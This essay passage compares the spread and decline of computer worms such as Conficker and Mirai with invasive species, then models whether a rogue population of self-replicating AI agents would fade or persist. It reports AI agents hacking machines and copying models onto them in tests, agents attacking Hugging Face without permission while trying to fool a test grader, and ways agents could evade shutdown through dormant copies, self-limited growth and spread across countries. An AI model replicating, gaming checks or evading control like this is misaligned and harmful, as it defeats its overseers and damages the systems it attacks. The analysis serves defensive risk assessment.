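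Slammer, released in January 2003, spread far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. When they announced the results, they put the number of victims at 75,000 or more. At the initial rate, a single copy could become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Hardly anyone could have patched a machine in that time, so Slammer is a clear case of a population that grew until it filled its habitat.

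### Blaster after the outbreak

Blaster began infecting Windows computers on 11 August 2003, nearly four weeks after Microsoft released a patch. Researchers tracked it by monitoring about 16 million unused internet addresses, where any incoming traffic was suspicious. The number of infected addresses they saw peaked at nearly 15,000 an hour, then halved about every 12 hours for four days. The decline then levelled off. A year later the researchers still saw as many as 500 infected addresses in an hour, although Blaster would have disappeared in about a week if the early rate of decline had continued.

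By 2004, Blaster had largely moved to new networks. Of the small local networks infected that year, 73 per cent had not appeared in the data from the original outbreak. The worm persisted by reaching new sites as it disappeared from old ones, much as a water plant can persist across many ponds.

Microsoft released a removal tool for the Blaster worm in January 2004. Millions of people downloaded it, but the number of infected addresses hardly changed. The people whose computers kept spreading the worm were probably the least likely to download it. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that Microsoft's software was still removing 500 to 800 copies a day.

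### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected Windows machines. About a third of Windows machines still lacked the relevant patch two months later. Infected machines checked a changing list of web domains for instructions. In early 2009, an international group of companies and researchers took control of most of these domains, which largely cut the worm's creators off from their botnet. The group's servers then logged the infected machines that tried to connect.

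Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these logs to follow Conficker in 62 countries until September 2014. They fitted a logistic curve up to the peak in each country and an exponential decline after it:

bots(t) = He^(−γ(t − t_P))

H is the number of infected machines at the peak, t_P is the time of the peak, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, or a loss of 37 per cent a year. Annual losses by country ranged from about 23 to more than 50 per cent.

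Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010. The patches were much older, and the police made arrests only in 2011, so neither explains the timing. Asghari and colleagues think the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and that people then gradually cleaned or replaced the infected ones. They considered standard epidemic models but rejected them, partly because different combinations of infection and repair rates could fit the same curve. The measured decline is therefore a net rate, and people may have been cleaning machines faster than it suggests while other machines were being reinfected.

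Conficker did not decline measurably faster in countries that had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, such as Germany, Japan and Australia (P = 0.54), although with so few such countries the test could have missed a modest benefit. Internet companies may have ignored Conficker because its creators could no longer use it. The infected machines were still a risk, since about 15 per cent of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs.

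In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. Its remaining hosts therefore seem to have belonged to people who were unusually slow to replace their computers.

More than five million machines were infected in early 2011. A loss of 37 per cent a year would leave about 900,000 by September 2014, which is close to the nearly one million that Asghari and colleagues report. If the decline continued at the median rate, roughly 3,000 would be left in late 2026, or about 40,000 at the slowest national rate. These are extrapolations, and the true number could be higher if the last infected machines are the most neglected.

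### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai infected home routers, security cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying common factory passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis and colleagues tracked the botnet from its appearance in August 2016. It infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, and its size fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September. It peaked at 600,000 in late November but had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, 83 per cent below the peak and 67 per cent below the top of the September range.

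Restarting a device removed Mirai, so the botnet could stay large only by constantly reinfecting devices. The November surge came from a new version that exploited a bug in some home routers, and it faded after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Much of the longer decline happened in a few companies' networks. Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5 per cent of its infected devices, which accounted for about a sixth of the total decline. This suggests that some network operators had intervened.

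After Mirai's source code became public on 30 September 2016, other people soon released their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. Internet lookups suggest that newer botnets had overtaken the original by mid-October. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices to record 300 million attempted infections by Mirai and its relatives. Particular strains tended to dominate particular networks, and malware authors adopted their competitors' strategies over time.

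Mirai's descendants are still active. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) examines four of them, called Satori, Mukashi, Moobot and Sonic. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites a Cloudflare report that ranks Mirai-based traffic as the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in early 2025. That ranking measures impact rather than the number of infected devices, so it doesn't show whether more devices are infected now than in 2016.

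### Mozi and the package worms

Mozi, another botnet of routers and similar devices, appeared in 2019. Infected devices store the worm and pass it on, so it can spread without a central server. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update meant to shut it down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. Earlier research found about 17,000 a day in 2022, though differences in method make it hard to tell how far the population fell.

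Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi. The newest bug it exploits dates from 2022, and no new versions or instructions appeared during the study. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was 49 hours. Keeping 12,500 hosts infected at that average duration would take about 6,100 new infections a day, or more than two million a year. Most of these are probably repeat infections of the same devices.

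New habitat also helps worms. From September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one internet provider in Pakistan rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected old, vulnerable devices to the network. Adding such devices corresponds to raising n in the model, and would explain how a worm that no longer changes can still boom locally.

A small core of devices also helps keep the botnet connected. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 devices that stayed active the whole time they monitored the botnet's contact lists. These made up only 0.02 per cent of the network, but 71 per cent of the other devices had listed at least one of them as a contact. Removing them might disrupt communication within the botnet, but infected devices could still find new victims by trying addresses.

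Worms can also spread through shared code. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that programmers build into their own software. It stole programmers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing the malware. This was much easier than cleaning thousands of routers, because the infected packages were all in one library. But the underlying weakness remained, and a second version of the worm spread through hundreds of packages that November.

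### Addresses are not machines

Most of these numbers are based on internet addresses, which can greatly exaggerate the size of an infection. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore, Shannon and claffy found Code Red at two million addresses, but at no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers assign addresses temporarily, so one infected machine can be counted many times.

The bias differs between countries. Asghari and colleagues note that German customers typically got a new address every day, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months, so a German machine could be counted seven times in a weekly total and a Dutch one only once. To reduce this bias, they used the average number of addresses per hour. This average misses machines that are switched off, but it works for measuring rates of decline if the missing share stays fairly constant.

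Shared addresses cause the opposite error, because several infected machines behind one provider's address can be counted as one. Asghari and colleagues excluded India for this reason. A change in how addresses are used can also look like a bust. Conficker seemed to drop sharply in China in late 2010, possibly because many machines had switched to a newer type of address that the logging servers couldn't record.

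Different observation points can also give very different totals. Researchers monitoring Blaster saw at most 106,000 addresses in a day, while a collection of firewall logs showed 208,000. Microsoft reported that its tool had helped clean eight million computers.

Small observation points miss most of a worm's activity. Mohammed and colleagues recorded attempted infections using about 2,000 decoy addresses out of 4.3 billion possible addresses. A device that tried addresses at random would need about two million attempts, on average, to hit a decoy. The decoys missed 172,706 hosts that the team found through Mozi's contact lists, but a much larger set of monitored addresses recorded all except 6,065 of them.

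### Invasions in a digital world

Researchers can avoid these counting problems by studying self-copying programs in a simulation, where they can record every copy. In one such simulation, Avida, programs compete for processing time and space, and they evolve because copying sometimes introduces errors. Some programs are parasites that take processing time from others.

In *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) took parasites from an early stage of a simulated community and released them into a later stage of it. They compared each invaded community with an identical copy that they left alone.

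Most invaders died out quickly and had little effect. Only 3.1 per cent left descendants that lasted for at least 50,000 time steps, but those descendants made up an average of 53 per cent of the parasites at that point. The number of host types changed substantially in 1.1 per cent of the invasions, falling by up to 32 per cent or rising by up to 12 per cent. Where the invaders persisted, the hosts usually became less diverse.

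This resembles the pattern in nature, where most introduced species fail and a few become dominant. In the experiment, self-copying programs produced this pattern without people repairing them or writing new versions. However, the invaders were parasites returning to descendants of their old hosts, and some hosts may have kept their resistance. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often a new computer worm will succeed.

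### Human repair and human authors

Computer worms and invasive species share some dynamics. Slammer's growth slowed as fewer vulnerable machines remained to infect, as the logistic equation predicts, and Blaster and Mozi have persisted by infecting new machines or reinfecting old ones. Competition can also replace one worm with another. Mirai removes some rival malware from the devices it infects, and its descendants displaced it, much as quagga mussels displaced zebra mussels.

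Other changes depend on people in ways that have no close biological equivalent. Code Red stopped on a date its author had chosen. A company can make thousands of routers immune with one update, whereas a native species usually needs generations to evolve resistance. A worm's authors can also suddenly enlarge its habitat by adding a new way to infect machines, as happened with Mirai in November 2016.

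Unlike predation and disease, human repair also depends on whether people think a worm is worth removing. Predators may eat more of an invader as it becomes common, even if it does no harm, but people may leave a worm alone if it causes no obvious trouble, as some internet companies apparently did with Conficker. Taking control of a botnet away from its creators can therefore make the worm less harmful but help it last longer.

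Unlike most living invaders, an abandoned worm usually can't adapt when its habitat changes. Mozi should eventually disappear as people replace the devices it can infect, unless they keep connecting old ones or someone updates the worm. Worms that use AI agents to find new weaknesses might be able to adapt.

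## Whether a rogue AI population would fade or persist

Unlike Mozi, a rogue AI population might be able to update itself. It would consist of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act on their own. Nobody has yet observed such a population sustaining itself. In controlled tests, agents have broken into machines and installed working copies of AI models there, and in one incident agents attacked a real company without permission. But people launched those agents and paid for their computing power.

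### Replication in controlled tests

In 2025, Sid Black and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), getting a copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model needs a success rate of only about 7 per cent per try to have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. RepliBench also scored the parts separately, so it couldn't show whether a model could do them all in a row.

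Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence. They told each agent to break into a second machine and install a language model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy responded.

| Model | Released | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
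| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 33% | 27% |

Qwen3.6-27B could copy itself because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a larger Qwen model instead. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, so the numbers in the table will probably be out of date soon.

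The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, with each copy launching the next attack. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the run. In a separate set of tests, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first machine to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third.

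The test conditions were very favourable to replication. Every target had one easy weakness, no defences and enough computing power to run the model, and nobody tried to find or remove the copies. The tests therefore measured additions, b in the growth equation, while losses, d, were zero. They also provide little evidence about whether agents would replicate unprompted, because the instructions told them to. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure.

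### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test.

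The agents achieved things together that they probably couldn't have achieved alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents that were in contact when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it.

A graph of their activity looks like a boom and bust. Messages began on 8 July, peaked on 11 July and dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why the runs ended together. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

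However, this population could not sustain itself. It grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had already launched, which is closer to immigration than to birth, so it could not have kept growing once OpenAI stopped launching them. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the drop is not evidence that the company's monitoring worked.

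The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they expect some errors remain. They also did not examine the period after 13 July, when OpenAI says agents compromised more of its systems.

METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An agent that fakes a test result isn't copying itself, so the incident count can't be used to estimate the size of any rogue population.

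### A threshold for growth

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt the ecologists' growth equation to agents that cooperate. They count active AI systems, so a stored copy of a model doesn't count until it runs and can help to add more. Their equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

N is the number of agents at time t, and τ is the average duration of an attempt to add more. All the agents work on the same attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If the attempt succeeds, the population gains an average of κ new agents for each existing one. During each attempt, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents, for example because someone detects them or they run out of money.

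If the agents worked separately, each would have a fixed chance of success, q, and the population would grow whenever q was above μ/κ, however few agents there were. If they cooperated, growth would also depend on the number of agents, because a larger group can try more approaches.

To get a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions. If each step offers B options, looking one step further ahead takes about B times as much work. They assume that each extra bit of depth eliminates the same fraction of the remaining failures, and that the work a group can do is proportional to its size. The probability of failure then falls as a power of N:

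1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that someone has tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the threshold:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

This works only if κ is larger than μ. Otherwise even certain success could not make up for the losses.

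In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time. The ratio μ/κ is 0.2, so the agents would need to succeed 20 per cent of the time to replace their losses, and the group declines. With β = 0.035, the threshold for growth is 16 × 1.125^28.6, or about 463 agents. A larger group would grow even though its individual agents are no more capable. This is a strong Allee effect, which might also eliminate a sparse population of ants.

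If defenders doubled the loss fraction, μ, the ratio would rise to 0.4 and the threshold to 16 × 1.5^28.6, or about 1.7 million agents. If they let μ halve, the threshold would drop to 16. The threshold is this sensitive to μ because β is small. Doubling the number of agents eliminates only 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures, so offsetting a modest increase in losses takes a huge increase in numbers.

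Crawley and Tanaka chose these parameters for illustration and say that the theory isn't meant to make precise predictions about real populations. They compared it with OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, which gave values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. In the example, those values put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents. Each value comes from only three group sizes, and the test did not involve adding agents. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than in the groups with published results on hacking.

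The assumption about κ may matter even more. It implies that one success lets every existing agent add more, so a group of 10,000 gains a hundred times as many agents as a group of 100. That might be true if the agents found a flaw shared by many machines. If a success instead opens up one data centre with room for 1,000 agents, however large the group is, then with μ = 0.2 and the other values unchanged, the population has no threshold or explosive growth and settles at about 1,120 agents.

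### Adding limits

Crawley and Tanaka's main model has no resource limit. Once a population passes the threshold it grows forever, so the model can't produce a plateau or a bust. (In one of their variants, large groups get in each other's way, and growth stops at about 2,610 agents.) They suggest letting κ and μ change with N. A simple way to do this is

κ(N) = κ₀(1 − N/M)

μ(N) = μ₀(1 + N/D)

M is the number of agents that would use up all the computing power the population can reach. D is the number of agents at which detection doubles the loss fraction. Suppose κ₀ is 1, μ₀ is 0.2, M is 1 million and D is 50,000, and the other values are the same as in the example.

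Additions now exceed losses only between about 500 and 24,000 agents. A population that starts below 500 dies out, and one that starts above 500 ends up at about 24,000. If detection rises faster with population size, so that D is 9,000 or less, losses exceed additions at every size, so any population dies out.

If κ and μ respond immediately, the population can't overshoot, because it stops growing when it reaches the plateau. But defenders usually respond late. Suppose the loss fraction depends on how many agents there were some number of attempts earlier, while shortages of computing power still take effect immediately. The table shows approximate numerical solutions for a growing population that starts with a few thousand agents.

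| Delay in attempts | First peak | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Levels off at 24,000 |
| 10 | 29,000 | Dips to 22,000, then settles at 24,000 |
| 16 | 46,000 | Falls to 7,000, then booms again |
| 24 | 96,000 | Falls below 500 and dies out |

With a delay of less than about four attempts, the population still levels off smoothly. With a delay of more than about 15, the swings continue indefinitely. With a delay of 24, losses remain high long after most of the agents are gone, which pushes the population below the threshold.

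This result doesn't justify a slow response by defenders. The peak is four times the plateau, and the population dies out only because defenders keep removing agents at the full rate for another 24 attempts while the numbers collapse. People often lose interest much sooner than that, as they did with Conficker.

A bust can also happen without a delay if conditions change. If a security update doubled μ₀, a population that had levelled off at 24,000 agents would fall below 500 in about 20 attempts. It would continue to decline even if losses then returned to their old level.

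### Why it might fade

AI agents need far more computing power than ordinary malware. Mirai could run on a cheap security camera, but Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Few of the devices that worms usually infect could run a model like that, so AI agents would have a much smaller habitat. The owners of such expensive machines are also more likely to notice that someone else is using them.

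This is one reason many security experts doubted a warning that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) explains that Amodei was imagining a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, replied that such a swarm would need models and computing power, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports Lee's argument that a company can cut off agents that use its commercial model, while agents running on an open-weight model still have to pay for computing.

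The first half of Lee's argument is stronger than the second. A provider that identified the accounts involved could stop thousands of agents in one day, and few invasive species face such a sudden loss. But agents on stolen machines don't pay for computing, so they are limited instead by how many suitable machines they can take and how long they can keep them.

Agents that do pay their running costs have to earn money. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent breaks even only if its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, using tools, renting computers, making payments and retrying failed work. The paper mentions an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and systems that cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with both figures would have only about $32 a week left over, though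 the figures come from different systems. Earnings per agent would probably also fall as more agents offered the same service.

Detection should rise as the population grows because each extra agent leaves more traces. A larger population may also make people more willing to act. In the extended model, detection alone can prevent growth if D is small enough.

Patching makes attempts less likely to succeed. If it cut the success rate of 16 agents from 10 to 5 per cent, the threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's example would rise from 463 to about 2,200. A population of 1,000 would then begin to shrink, even if nobody had found any of the agents.

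Defenders could use newer models to find and fix weaknesses before older agents exploited them, and rival agents running on newer models could take over the older agents' machines, much as Mirai's descendants displaced the original. People might also introduce a competitor on purpose. iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of research by the think tank RAND, describes "digital vermin", self-replicating programs that would compete with a rogue AI for computing power, but warns that a superior rogue AI might outmanoeuvre them. The snails released in the Society Islands are another reason to be wary of the idea.

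If there is a threshold, defenders also don't need to find every agent. They could cut communication instead. Suppose a population of 1,000 depends on a shared channel, and defenders split it into four groups of 250 that can't reach one another. Each group is below the toy example's threshold of 463, so all four decline even though the defenders haven't removed any agents.

### Why it might persist

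Air and colleagues point out that people can't contain a spreading agent at a single point, because they have to disable every copy. In 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Either ability could keep a population going after its creators lost control of it or lost interest.

According to Qu and colleagues, a rogue population persists if it starts new agents faster than people take old ones down, which is the same condition as b > d. They argue that agents able to pay for their own computing could survive without a human sponsor, though they concede there is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. In one test they cite, even leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. That result is from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence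 about what agents could earn today.

Open-weight models remove the easiest point of control, since no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. They may also help a population keep up with newer models. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent chose to download the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. An agent that can do this could presumably download a better model when one comes out. The old model would disappear, but the population would continue under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, which counts any active system that helps add more systems, whether or not it is an exact copy.

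Learning could lower the threshold too. If the group of 16 agents improved its success rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 90. Defenders also learn, so the outcome depends on which side improves faster.

Copies that aren't running are hard to notice and cost almost nothing to store. Like seeds in the soil, they could survive the loss of every active agent. Suppose a population leaves 1,000 dormant copies and people happen to delete 1 per cent of those remaining each month. About 485 would be left after six years. If they all restarted on the same day, they could exceed the threshold, whereas copies that restarted one at a time would die out. By then, however, people might have patched the weaknesses the copies could exploit.

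Spreading across many countries would protect agents from any one government or company. The chain that Air and colleagues ran crossed three continents in under three hours, while legal requests between countries generally take much longer. A government might also not know whom to ask. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US security officials found that identifying who was responsible was a key need. But agents in different countries can help one another only if they stay in contact, and defenders could detect or cut that contact.

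A population that planned ahead could also limit its own growth. In the extended model, detection raises the loss fraction by 48 per cent at 24,000 agents but by only 4 per cent at 2,000. A population that stopped at 2,000 would attract much less attention and would avoid the overshoot that can lead to extinction. All the agents would have to keep to the limit, because any that kept copying themselves would soon outnumber the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had developed conventions for pausing and vetoing one another's work, but that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

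In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread globally. Disrupting the internet would severely damage society and probably wouldn't reach every copy. A rogue AI population might still dwindle, as Conficker did, but Conficker ran on ageing computers, while machines that can run AI models are becoming more common.

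Rogue agents seem most likely to fade if they depend on a commercial model or on money from a human sponsor, because someone can cut off either one. Agents seem least likely to fade if they run an open-weight model on stolen or self-funded machines and can switch to newer models. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR expects rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so evidence that today's agents would fade may not apply for long.

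### What to look for

Fading would look more likely if replication success dropped steeply when targets had ordinary defences and someone was actively looking for the copies. It would also look more likely if a controlled test showed that groups of 1,000 agents are hardly better than groups of 16 at gaining new machines. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the size of test populations gradually and measuring how success changes, which would show whether there is a threshold and roughly where it lies. Real incidents would also point to fading if agents usually stopped within hours or days of losing their sponsor without having started any others, because the population would then be losing agents faster than it gained them.

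Persistence would look more likely if investigators found agents that other agents had launched, still running months after the last human payment. A population that came back after a takedown, or was running a newer model than it started with, would be more worrying. Investigators would have to count active agents rather than internet addresses or stored copies, for much the same reasons that older botnets were hard to measure.

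If the count of rogue agents fell, investigators could not tell at first whether the agents were dying out, had gone dormant, had limited their numbers or had become better at hiding. Investigators could look for stored copies and check whether the weaknesses the agents had exploited were still open. They would also need to keep looking for much longer than the population took to boom.

Even a population that was certain to fade could do great harm at its peak. One executive told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In the extended model, the population with the slowest defenders dies out, but first it reaches 96,000 agents, four times as many as the population that persists. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, but by then the agents had broken into the company's servers.
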